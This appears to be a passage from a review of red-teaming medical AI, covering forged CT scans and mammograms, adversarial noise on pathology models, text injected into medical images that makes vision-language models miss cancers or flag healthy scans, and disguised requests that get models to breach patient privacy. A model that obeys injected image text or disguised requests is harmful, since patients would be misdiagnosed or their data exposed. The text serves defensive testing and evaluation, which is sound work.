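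Their example was a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had required a model to confirm from a photograph that each operation was necessary, a doctor like him could have added noise to the borderline photographs, where even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove the model wrong. Insurers might alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could alter images to make tumours in a trial appear to shrink.

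A doctor who controls the file could cheat more simply by submitting a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that this would be easier to catch. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything submitted before. An image with added noise would pass these checks because it still shows the right patient.

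This answer works only if insurers run such checks. If they don't, someone can swap images instead, which takes less effort than adding adversarial noise and requires no knowledge of the model. Finlayson and colleagues also describe how some doctors already choose the billing codes that pay best, which involves no images. An insurer commissioning a red team should therefore have it try swapped images and misleading codes before adversarial noise.

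The argument reached a wider audience through the journal *Science*, where Finlayson, Bowers, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, suggested that regulators assess resilience to these attacks when they review devices. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of the article's authors worked, acknowledged that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research. (A later section covers recorded attacks on hospitals.)

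In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objected that adversarial examples closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the recommendations in the article he was responding to might do more harm than good. For instance, if a model wrongly rejects a patient who needs surgery, her doctor might photograph the lesion from different angles until the model accepts her. A rule against manipulating the model could stop the doctor from correcting its error.

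### Adding and removing a tumour

Zhou and colleagues argue that adding noise to an image may expose the attack, because a radiologist can still see the tumour that the model missed. An attacker can avoid this by changing the anatomy shown in the image.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, altered CT scans of the lungs to add or remove signs of cancer. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The software blanks out a small cube of the scan and generates new tissue to fit the surroundings. A GAN trained on large nodules fills the gap with what looks like cancer, and another trained on tiny harmless nodules fills it with tissue that looks healthy.

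Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans. The researchers had added cancer to 30 of these and removed it from another 30. Half of the 20 unaltered scans showed cancer. The researchers did not tell the radiologists the purpose of the trial or that some scans were fake.

The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases in which the researchers had added it. They agreed that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. The paper reports that the radiologists declared 94% of the patients healthy when the researchers had removed cancer, although its detailed results give 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. The radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The paper also reports that a lung-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition misdiagnosed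 every altered scan, but the detailed results show that it still detected cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which the researchers had removed it.

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the same radiologists 20 more scans, five of each kind. Even with the warning, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had cancer added and 87% of those whose scans had cancer removed. These figures are imprecise because they represent only 9 and 13 of 15 readings, from three radiologists reading five scans each. The paper also gives attack success rates of 70% and 90% for this trial, but these appear to include the screening model, which could not be warned. The radiologists also mistook a significant number of genuine findings for fakes.

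Mirsky and colleagues also tested a simpler forgery, using a program that pasted copies of real tumours into healthy scans. They asked one of the radiologists to pick out the fakes. The radiologist identified all 10 but also labelled 3 of 10 genuine scans as fake. The researchers didn't test the method on a radiologist who wasn't expecting fakes and might have missed them.

The trials left out the earlier scans and clinical notes that hospital radiologists can often consult. A large tumour that has vanished since last month should make them suspicious. However, the researchers demonstrated the attacker's access in practice by intercepting scans of a medical dummy on a hospital's working network, with the hospital's permission.

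Mirsky and colleagues say the best defence is for the scanner to sign each file digitally, so that the viewing software can detect later changes. The standard file format for medical images already allows this, but they had not seen a hospital archive use it. Signatures would expose added noise and false tumours, but not an adversarial patch stuck to a camera lens, because the patch alters the picture before any file exists. Finlayson and colleagues raised the possibility of such a patch in eye clinics. Hospitals may also be slow to adopt signatures. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a disease-coding scheme published in 1978.

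### Can radiologists recognise a fake mammogram?

Zhou and colleagues used GANs to add cancerous tissue to mammograms or remove it. The diagnostic model they built correctly classified 363 of 438 unaltered test images. Altering those 363 changed the model's classification of 251 (69.1%). It did so for 42 of the 44 images where they removed cancer and 209 of the 319 where they added it. These rates exclude the images the model had already misclassified, including 30 of the 74 that showed cancer.

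It is debatable whether the model was wrong about the altered images, because if the GAN has erased a tumour completely, "no cancer" correctly describes the image the model received. The model distinguished fake cancers from fake healthy breasts better than it distinguished real ones, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.82 at the higher of the two resolutions tested. Training the model to ignore adversarial noise would not help against such an attack. The hospital would need a way to detect altered files.

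The researchers also tested whether people could spot the fakes. They recruited five breast-imaging specialists and told them only that they would assess some mammograms. The specialists judged whether each image was real or said they were unsure, and they gave no diagnoses. After two warm-up rounds with 200 real images, they assessed 436 randomly chosen images, half of them fake. They then studied 100 real images side by side with altered versions and assessed another 440.

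| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised, before training | Real images recognised, before | Fakes recognised, after training | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The published range of 29% to 71% comes from the first column of results and means little without the second. Flipping a coin for each image would identify about half the fakes and half the real images. Before training, the reader with 13 years' experience did only slightly better than that. The reader with 12 years' experience recognised fewer fakes but raised almost no false alarms, which is more useful. Training helped this reader, but it made the reader with 13 years' experience more suspicious of all images, real and fake,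 and the least experienced reader became worse at recognising fakes.

The readers worked under far more favourable conditions than they would in a clinic. They could answer "not real", so they knew there might be fakes, and half the images were fake. The best reader mistook 6% of the real images for fakes. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, this reader would wrongly flag about 600 real ones and have a 71% chance of catching the fake. This reader's false-alarm rate also varied, and was 40% in the second warm-up round, where every image was real but the readers didn't know it.

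Unlike the lung study, this experiment can't show how many patients the radiologists would have misdiagnosed. A radiologist might not notice that an image is fake but still find something in it that needs a biopsy.

### Network type and the size of the change

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) tested whether some kinds of network resist attack better than others. It compared a convolutional network, which builds its analysis from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and relates each square to all the others. Both had to identify the type of kidney cancer in tissue slides from 249 patients.

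Without an attack, the convolutional network and the transformer performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958. Under the strongest of three white-box attacks, the convolutional network's AUROC fell to 0.429, while the transformer's fell only to 0.827. The researchers recommended building pathology products on transformers.

The changes in these attacks were very small, however, with the limit ε at most 0.0015. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, that is about 0.4 of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and saving the slide as an ordinary 8-bit image would round the change away. An attacker would then have to alter the pixel values inside the diagnostic software, after it had opened the file.

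With ε at 0.1, the same type of attack changed the convolutional network's answer on 64.0% of image tiles and the transformer's on 60.9%, so most of the transformer's advantage had gone. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues considered attacks of this size less relevant in practice, reasoning that people begin to notice the noise at about 0.1. But they measured that threshold at 0.13 for noise designed against the transformer and 0.19 for noise designed against the convolutional network. Those thresholds came from one doctor looking at altered versions of three tiles, which is too little evidence to settle whether people would notice the noise at 0.1.

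Training the convolutional network on attacked images raised its score under the strongest attack from 0.429 to 0.932, while its score on clean images fell only from 0.960 to 0.954. But a different attack, which removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise, still succeeded on 69% to 76% of tiles. Buyers of a "hardened" model therefore have reason to ask whether the developer tested it on a type of attack not used in training.

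### One pattern for many models

Finlayson and colleagues worried that transfer attacks would be easier because nearly all the successful medical image models of the time were adapted from a few networks trained on the same everyday photographs. Pathology now relies on shared models in a similar way. Laboratories take a foundation model, a large network trained on up to millions of slides, and add a small classifier for their own task. An attack on the foundation model could affect every classifier built on it.

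Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single noise pattern, d, that would disrupt any slide image. If f(x) is the list of numbers with which the foundation model describes image x, the attacker looks for the d that solves

minimise the average over i of cos(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + d)), subject to no pixel changing by more than ε.

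Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The formula doesn't use a diagnosis, so the attacker doesn't need to know what any laboratory uses the model for.

The researchers computed the pattern on one foundation model, UNI2-h, and tested it on images of nine tissue types. It cut the accuracy of a classifier built on UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%, about the same as guessing. Without further adjustment, the same pattern cut the accuracy of a classifier built on Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5% and one built on Prov-Gigapath from 96.4% to 48.7%. It also worked on two convolutional networks. On one set of images, their accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.9% and from 83.1% to 20.0%.

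Patterns tailored to individual images were even more damaging than the universal pattern, reducing accuracy on those images to zero, but accuracy on other images stayed at 95.0%. An attacker with a copy of a patient's slide would choose a tailored pattern to harm that patient, but the universal pattern would be the better choice for disrupting a whole laboratory.

These foundation models are mostly transformers, so the result qualifies the advice to rely on transformers for protection. The noise was much stronger than in the kidney study, with a limit of 20 steps out of 255 (about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is close to the level at which the 2022 transformer lost most of its advantage. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but report clear visual changes in another dataset.

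The effect was smaller when a model combined many parts of a slide. SlideChat, a vision-language model, answers diagnostic questions about whole slides. A pattern designed against its image-processing component reduced its accuracy across all tasks from 54.2% to 49.1%. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6% on whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, which matters for treatment. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining the parts doesn't remove the damage. That is true for the receptor question, but the overall loss of 5 percentage points is much smaller than the collapse they found on single image patches. SlideChat's accuracy was also lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

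### Heart traces, written reports and invented X-rays

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltages. An attacker can limit the change to each voltage, as with each pixel in an image. *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* lists such attacks among the problems facing models that interpret heart recordings. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that a single pattern can sometimes fool a network no matter which input it is added to.

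A test designed for photographs has to be adapted for ECGs. Noise that is invisible in the texture of a tissue slide may look jagged on the thin line of an ECG, so testers should limit how rough the change is as well as how large. Many hospitals also keep ECGs on paper or as PDF files, and printing or converting a trace could erase a small alteration, so testers should put altered traces through the same steps as the hospital's own recordings.

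Newer models write a whole report instead of choosing a label. Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026), in *No Evidence of Disease*, attacked two models that write reports on chest CT scans, by altering both the scan and the text prompt that accompanies it. They made the models leave out dangerous findings, such as nodules, or invent them. Changing the prompt as well as the scan requires more access than changing the scan alone. (The next section covers instructions hidden in the image itself.)

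Testing models that generate reports also requires a stricter definition of a successful attack. A report can change in many harmless ways, so counting altered words will overstate the danger. Irshad and colleagues focused on changes that could plausibly cause a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary biopsy.

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) based their test images on mistakes that clinicians make. They listed which of 17 clinical findings, such as a nodule, each chest X-ray report mentioned. They then added or deleted findings to imitate mistaken or overlooked ones, produced a new report to match, and used an image generator to create an X-ray from it. They tested seven leading models from a chest X-ray competition on these images. Models that resisted ordinary noise attacks well tended to do significantly worse on the generated X-rays.

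The comparison shows that resistance to noise doesn't guarantee resistance to other changes. But if someone deletes "nodule" from a report and the generator draws a chest without one, a model that finds no nodule has read the new image correctly, even if the original patient had cancer. Before counting errors, a tester should therefore have radiologists label the generated images without seeing the reports. Generated X-rays are also poorly suited to fraud, because an insurer could compare one with the patient's earlier images and notice different anatomy.

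### Cleared products and the doctor's decision

None of these studies attacked a product that a regulator had cleared for sale. Several teams trained their own models, and the others used public research models or competition entries. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues named two commercial pathology products, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, but tested neither. They presumed from public information that both used convolutional networks. A commercial product might reject unusual files or combine several models, so its failure rate could differ considerably from that of a research model with the same architecture.

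The studies also provide little evidence about how doctors and models perform together on altered images. Most of the success rates measure only the errors of a model working alone. The three radiologists who diagnosed the lung scans worked separately from the screening model. This gap matters most for noise attacks, where a model may miss a tumour that is still visible in the image. A radiologist may then overrule the model, or may trust it and look less carefully.

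A tester could measure this by giving radiologists the same altered images with and without the model's output, mixed in with many more ordinary cases, and counting the cancers they miss. For a product that works without a clinician, the model's error would be a much closer measure of the harm to patients. The FDA allowed the first such product, which screens for diabetic eye disease, in April 2018. If an attack makes it miss the disease, no doctor checks the result before the patient goes home.

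## Testing language and vision-language models that diagnose

Language models and vision-language models answer in free text, unlike most of the image models in the previous section. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Benchmarks* that hospitals are already piloting language models in patient chatbots and in software that helps clinicians make decisions.

These models give an attacker more ways to interfere. The typed question, the patient's notes, words printed on a scan and an earlier image in the same conversation can all change the answer. The answer can also be wrong in many ways. A model may name the right disease but leave out the advice to go to hospital, or recommend the right drug at ten times the dose. A tester can't detect such errors by comparing labels, so a clinician or another model has to judge each answer.

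### Words written into a scan

Prompt injection works on medical images much as it did on the printed signs that misdirected an experimental driving model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) showed four models images of confirmed cancers from 18 patients and asked for a description. The images included liver scans, endoscopy images, tissue slides and skin photographs. The researchers then added text telling the model to say that the organ looked healthy, either in the typed request, in the image itself or in an earlier image in the conversation. A licensed physician decided whether each answer missed the cancer.

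| Model tested by Clusmann and colleagues | Cancers missed, no added text | Cancers missed, added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers defined attack success as the difference between the miss rates with and without the attack, which is 67 percentage points for GPT-4o and 51 for Reka Core. Both models missed about 86% of the cancers they would otherwise have found. GPT-4o's attack success figure is higher because it found 78% of the cancers without an attack, while Reka Core found 59%.

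Text in almost the same colour as the background worked about as well as plain text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers with the faint text, fewer than with no added text. It probably could not read the faint text, and with only 18 patients, the lower miss rate than with no added text could be due to chance.

The team also tried reminding the models to act ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first copy's answer, and combining the two. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited. The reminder cut the share of injections that succeeded against it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

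Every image in this study showed cancer, so it could not measure false alarms. Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) did measure them in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*. They asked ten commercial models whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. In some conditions they added a visible radiology report to the image, and in others text that people could not see. They also tested defensive instructions meant to make the models resist such text. The table gives the median across the ten models.

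| Condition tested by Akbasli and colleagues | Tumour-free scans flagged | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scans | 41% | not applicable |
| Visible report | 100% | 97% |
| Hidden text | 84% | 57% |
| Hidden text, defensive instructions | 67% | 44% |

With the visible report, all ten models flagged every tumour-free scan. A radiologist would notice a report printed on a scan, but not the hidden text. The defensive instructions raised median accuracy under hidden text from 43% to 56%, compared with 69% on unaltered scans, but three models still flagged every tumour-free scan.

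Hidden text roughly doubled a false-alarm rate that was already far too high for clinical use. Other models are also strongly biased toward one answer even without an attack. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* compared four models on unaltered images and found that Llama 3.2 11B classified most cases as diseased, while MedGemma classified most as normal. An attack meant to make a model report disease would therefore seem to succeed against Llama even if it had no effect.

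A filter that looks only for commands would miss a false report, because the report contains no command. Removing all text from an image would also remove useful labels, such as the patient's name or a marker for left and right. Akbasli and colleagues recommend treating text in images as untrusted, recording where each image came from and requiring a person to verify the result.

### Wrong captions and altered backgrounds

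Misleading text can also be accidental, such as a caption from another patient's scan. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) tested models on images from eight medical datasets. They put an incorrect caption in the image or the typed prompt, or suggested a misleading answer. The table shows the models' accuracy at classifying whole images, where guessing would score 42%.

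| Model tested by Guasch-Martí and colleagues | No cue | Caption in image | Caption in prompt | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.2% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 38.5% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 78.8% | 1.2% | 18.8% | 45.4% |
| Aloe-Vision-72B (medical) | 63.0% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 75.0% |
| Aloe-Vision-72B, extra training | 66.6% | 16.2% | 51.0% | 63.5% |

GPT-5.2 scored 6.4%. If the caption had only confused the model, its score would have been close to chance, so it must usually have given the answer in the caption.

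The last row shows the team's own model after further training on 17,200 bone X-ray examples with misleading cues. The training also helped with other kinds of scan and did not reduce ordinary accuracy. But the model still did much worse than guessing when the caption was in the image, and it became less accurate when given a suggested answer. Every type of cue in the test had also appeared in the training.

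Text in a prompt can shift a model's prediction even if it contains no false medical claim. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) found that merely mentioning an MRI scan changed clinical models' predictions, even when no image was supplied. Testers can check for this with little extra work by running every case once without the image. If the score hardly changes, the model is probably relying on the text.

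An attacker can also alter the background of an image and leave the diseased area unchanged. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) did this to several kinds of medical image in *When Background Matters*. In one example, a model's description of a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a normal scan. A language model graded how harmful each change in the answer was, and the researchers multiplied that grade by the altered image's similarity to the original. The score was 0.67 for InternVL 8B and 0.41 for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

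A score of 0.41 could come from many slightly wrong answers or from fewer dangerous ones, so it does not mean that 41% of patients got a wrong diagnosis. The improvement over older attacks is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.225 as the best earlier score on GPT-5, but its results table lists an older attack at 0.33. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated the new attack above two older ones for its effect on the answer and for image quality, though experienced radiologists might notice changes that interns miss.

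### Rare anatomy in unaltered images

These models can fail on scans of patients with rare anatomy, even when no attacker is involved. About 1 person in 500, for example, has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at the bottom. Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, collected 100 images of rare variants like this and 100 of typical anatomy. They asked 25 models simple questions about the images, such as how many kidneys a scan shows or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy.

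| Tested by Mayer and colleagues | Typical anatomy, correct | Rare anatomy, correct | Rare anatomy, "typical" answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students (average) | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |

GPT-5 was wrong on 56.1% of the rare images. In about seven in eight of these errors (49.1% of the rare images), it gave the answer that would be right for most people. Overall accuracy hides this problem, as it hid the missed cancers in the first section. A model that reports two separate kidneys in everyone would make only about one error among 500 random patients.

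None of the obvious remedies helped much. Telling the models that the image might show rare anatomy improved accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points in seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points in the eighth. In the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model scored 25.0% on rare anatomy, and a model more than 100 times as large scored 25.9%. Giving models more time to reason changed accuracy on rare anatomy by at most 4 points. When allowed to answer "unsure", leading models did so for only 2.5% of the rare images.

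The team also wrote a few questions about treatment decisions that depend on the anatomy, since counting kidneys is different from diagnosing disease. On these questions, the three models tested did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy. Their reasoning suggested that they had failed to recognise the variants and tended to choose the more cautious option, which happened to be right for the rare cases. If the test had included only rare cases, this tendency would have looked like an ability to recognise the variants.

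The models received single images, whereas a radiologist could scroll through the whole scan. The study also doesn't cover software built for one task, such as outlining kidneys, which may handle these cases better.

### A program that rewrites exam questions

The 16 language models that Pan and colleagues tested had a median score of 86% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. To find out how often the models would still answer correctly if the questions changed, the researchers built a program that alters questions until the model gets them wrong.

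The program keeps only questions that the model answered correctly. It tells the model that more than one option may be right, a change that alone lowered the median score to 80%. A controlling model, OpenAI's o3, then chooses from six further changes.

| Change | What happens to the question | New correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options" replaces the right option | "None of the options" |
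| Question inversion | It asks, for example, which treatments are not the best | All the originally wrong options |
| Choice expansion | It gains several plausible wrong options | Unchanged |
| Narrative distraction | It gains irrelevant details, such as a pet's illness | Unchanged |
| Cognitive bait | It gains sentences favouring a wrong answer, such as colleagues' opinions | Unchanged |
| Physiological impossibility | A measurement becomes impossible, such as a temperature of 48°C | A new option saying that the text contains false information |

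If the model's answer doesn't match the new correct answer, the program records a failure and stops. If it matches, the controller goes back to the original question and tries a different change or combination of changes. Restarting keeps the question from drifting further from the original with each round. The controller has five rounds and can combine more than two changes only in the last two rounds.

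The researchers ran this test on each model using 100 questions it had already answered correctly. The median model failed on 94% of them, and the best model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

These rates describe a determined search, not a single altered question. If each attempt succeeded with probability q, independently of the others, the share of questions failed within five rounds would be

1 − (1 − q)⁵.

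A q of 43% would produce a 94% failure rate. For o4-mini, the corresponding q is about 21%. Both values are serious, but they are much closer to the effect one badly worded question might have.

Stopping at the first failure also gives faulty questions more influence. Physicians checked 100 examples of each of three types of change and judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options. If 4% of altered questions were faulty and a model "failed" only on those, it would still have a failure rate of 18% after five rounds. Faulty questions can't explain the main result, but they could affect buyers' comparisons of the best models.

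Pan and colleagues take the failures as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns, but the altered questions are also harder. Inversion, the most effective change, made models fail 60% of the time, and a model failed even if it found three of the four correct options. Physicians checked whether the questions were valid, but this doesn't show how many doctors would answer them correctly under the same rules. The researchers say inversion is unlikely in a clinic, unlike typing errors or a patient's mistaken beliefs, so a buyer should ask for separate results for each change.

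The team repeated the test on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a collection that 262 physicians helped OpenAI create. Each case comes with criteria such as "refer to the emergency department". The program picked a criterion that the model had met, altered the case once and checked whether the new answer still met it. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average. Any edit can change which points an open-ended answer includes, so a tester should also make harmless edits of similar length and subtract the failures they cause.

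### Privacy, bias and invented facts

To test privacy, Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that would break US or European privacy law if the model carried them out. In one, a clinician asks for a sick note that should not reveal the diagnosis. The clinician already has the patient's data, so the request tests whether the model helps someone share it improperly, not whether an outsider can steal it.

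The models produced improper text in 86% of cases. Telling them to follow privacy law lowered this to 67%. The researchers then disguised the requests, but only for models still failing less than 80% of the time. The most effective disguise was a reminder to respect the patient's privacy, placed inside the improper request. With all the disguises combined, the average failure rate rose to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 73%.

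The bias test used 415 multiple-choice questions about patients. The researchers asked each question five times and took the most common answer as the reference. The program then changed the patient's identity, language or emotional tone, or added a sentence designed to trigger a known thinking error, such as trusting a senior colleague too much. Any change in the answer counted as bias. The added sentence changed 81% of answers, and each of the other edits changed about 24%.

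The questions had no agreed right answer, so a changed answer could have been an improvement, and a senior colleague's opinion is sometimes useful evidence. The 24% for identity is more worrying, because a label such as "unhoused patient" replaced only the word "patient". But the program chose whichever label seemed most likely to change the answer, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models treat patients unequally in ordinary use.

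In the hallucination test, the researchers checked answers for false facts, invented references, faulty reasoning and unsafe advice. They used 131 unaltered questions that had already produced errors in every answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the set was deliberately difficult. They report an overall error rate of 74%, but their figures for proprietary models (62.6%) and open models (72.5%) average about 67%.

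The difference probably comes from a correction for the automated detector's mistakes. The detector caught 83% of known errors and, judging by its overall accuracy, cleared about 81% of sound answers. If 74 of 100 answers contained an error, it would flag about 62 of those and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 26, for a total of 67.

### How automated graders compare with clinicians

A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key or a reference, so they need no judge. For the other tests, Pan and colleagues used language models as judges and compared the judges' decisions with labels from clinicians or from earlier expert-reviewed datasets.

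| Test | Judge | Agreement with the expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench criteria | GPT-4.1 | 189 of 197 (95.9%) |
| Privacy | GPT-4o | 186 of 200 (93.0%) |
| Hallucination | A group of GPT-4o and o3 agents | 81.9% of 260 |

A judge that guesses will also agree with clinicians some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

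About half of the 260 answers in the hallucination set contained errors, so chance agreement is about 50%. The detector's agreement of 81.9% therefore gives a κ of (0.819 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.64. A version built on Claude models reached only 0.37, so the choice of judge can change a result considerably. Two physicians who independently reviewed the privacy answers had a κ of 0.95, so it was fairly clear whether an answer broke the rules.

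Guasch-Martí and colleagues used a majority vote of three models to grade open answers. Agreement among their human experts was 0.796, where 1 is perfect, and 0.812 with the automated vote included. They warn that such judges may favour longer answers. Explanations can also mislead a grader. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* that a model's written reasoning often sounds plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

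Average agreement gives little information about which mistakes a judge makes. Feier and colleagues tested eleven models on 690 written scenarios, with GPT-5 as the first judge. Clinicians reviewed about 10% of the answers, including all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections concerned emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and dangerous drug combinations. GPT-5 had scored answers too highly when they sounded caring but left out an essential safety step. It also missed some cases where a model changed its recommendation because of a patient's background, with no medical reason.

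All nine researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells healthcare AI, so buyers have reason to look for independent confirmation. The top model, X-BAI, averaged 0.984 out of 1, and the paper doesn't identify its maker. GPT-5 came second with 0.979 and was also the judge.

The researchers argue that a model's worst answer is a better indicator of patient safety than its average score. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, averaged 0.973 but had a lowest score of zero. But the lowest score depends on a single answer, and possibly on a single grading mistake. Ranked by lowest score, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo ties with GPT-5 at 0.53 and beats Claude Opus 4.1. The number of answers below an agreed safety threshold would be a steadier measure.

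GPT-4o averaged 0.948 in the vendor's test, but every model Pan and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, failed at least 69% of the altered exam questions. The two results are compatible because the vendor's test used fixed scenarios and gave partial credit, while Pan and colleagues' test allowed up to five attempts to find a failure and gave no partial credit. A score from either test is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the tester tried to make the model fail.

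### Which models the results cover

Developers replace these models every few months, and a new version may behave differently. The table lists the models in each of the main studies.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Clusmann and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), GPT-4o (May 2024), Reka Core (May 2024) |
| Akbasli and colleagues | Ten commercial models, which the abstract does not name |
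| Guasch-Martí and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GLM-4.5V, Kimi-VL, MiMo-VL, Qwen2-VL, Qwen3-VL, Chiron-o1, HuatuoGPT-Vision, Lingshu, Hulu-Med, Aloe-Vision |
| Ghosh and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL 8B, MedVLM-R1, BioMedLlama-Vision |
| Mayer and colleagues | GPT-5 (three sizes), Gemini 2.5 (three versions), Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Grok 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Small 3.2, GLM-4.5V, Gemma 3 (two sizes), Qwen3-VL (five sizes), MedGemma 4B, MedMO-4B, MedMO-8B Next, Lingshu-7B |
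| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024), o3-mini, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro previews, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 4 Scout |
| Feier and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, X-BAI, CALM v2 and v3 |

Newer general models still follow text injected into non-medical images. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), injected text succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The medical failure rates above may be too high or too low for these models, so a hospital considering one should have the tests repeated on the exact version it plans to use.

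## Testing diagnostic AI against ordinary differences between hospitals and patients

Even without an attacker, a diagnostic model can fail at a new hospital because scanners, patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals. The most direct test is to run the model on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran this test with 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained a network on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from a hospital network in Indiana.

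The model seemed to get worse in Indiana because its combined score on the first two sources was misleadingly high. When the researchers scored those sources separately, the AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so the model had never been very good at telling sick patients from healthy ones within a single hospital. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would score 0.861.

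A network can easily learn such a rule. The team trained another network to recognise the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that staff place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

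The hospital's identity is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. To test whether a pneumonia model would use it, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two sources. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources varied.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
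|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Both 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

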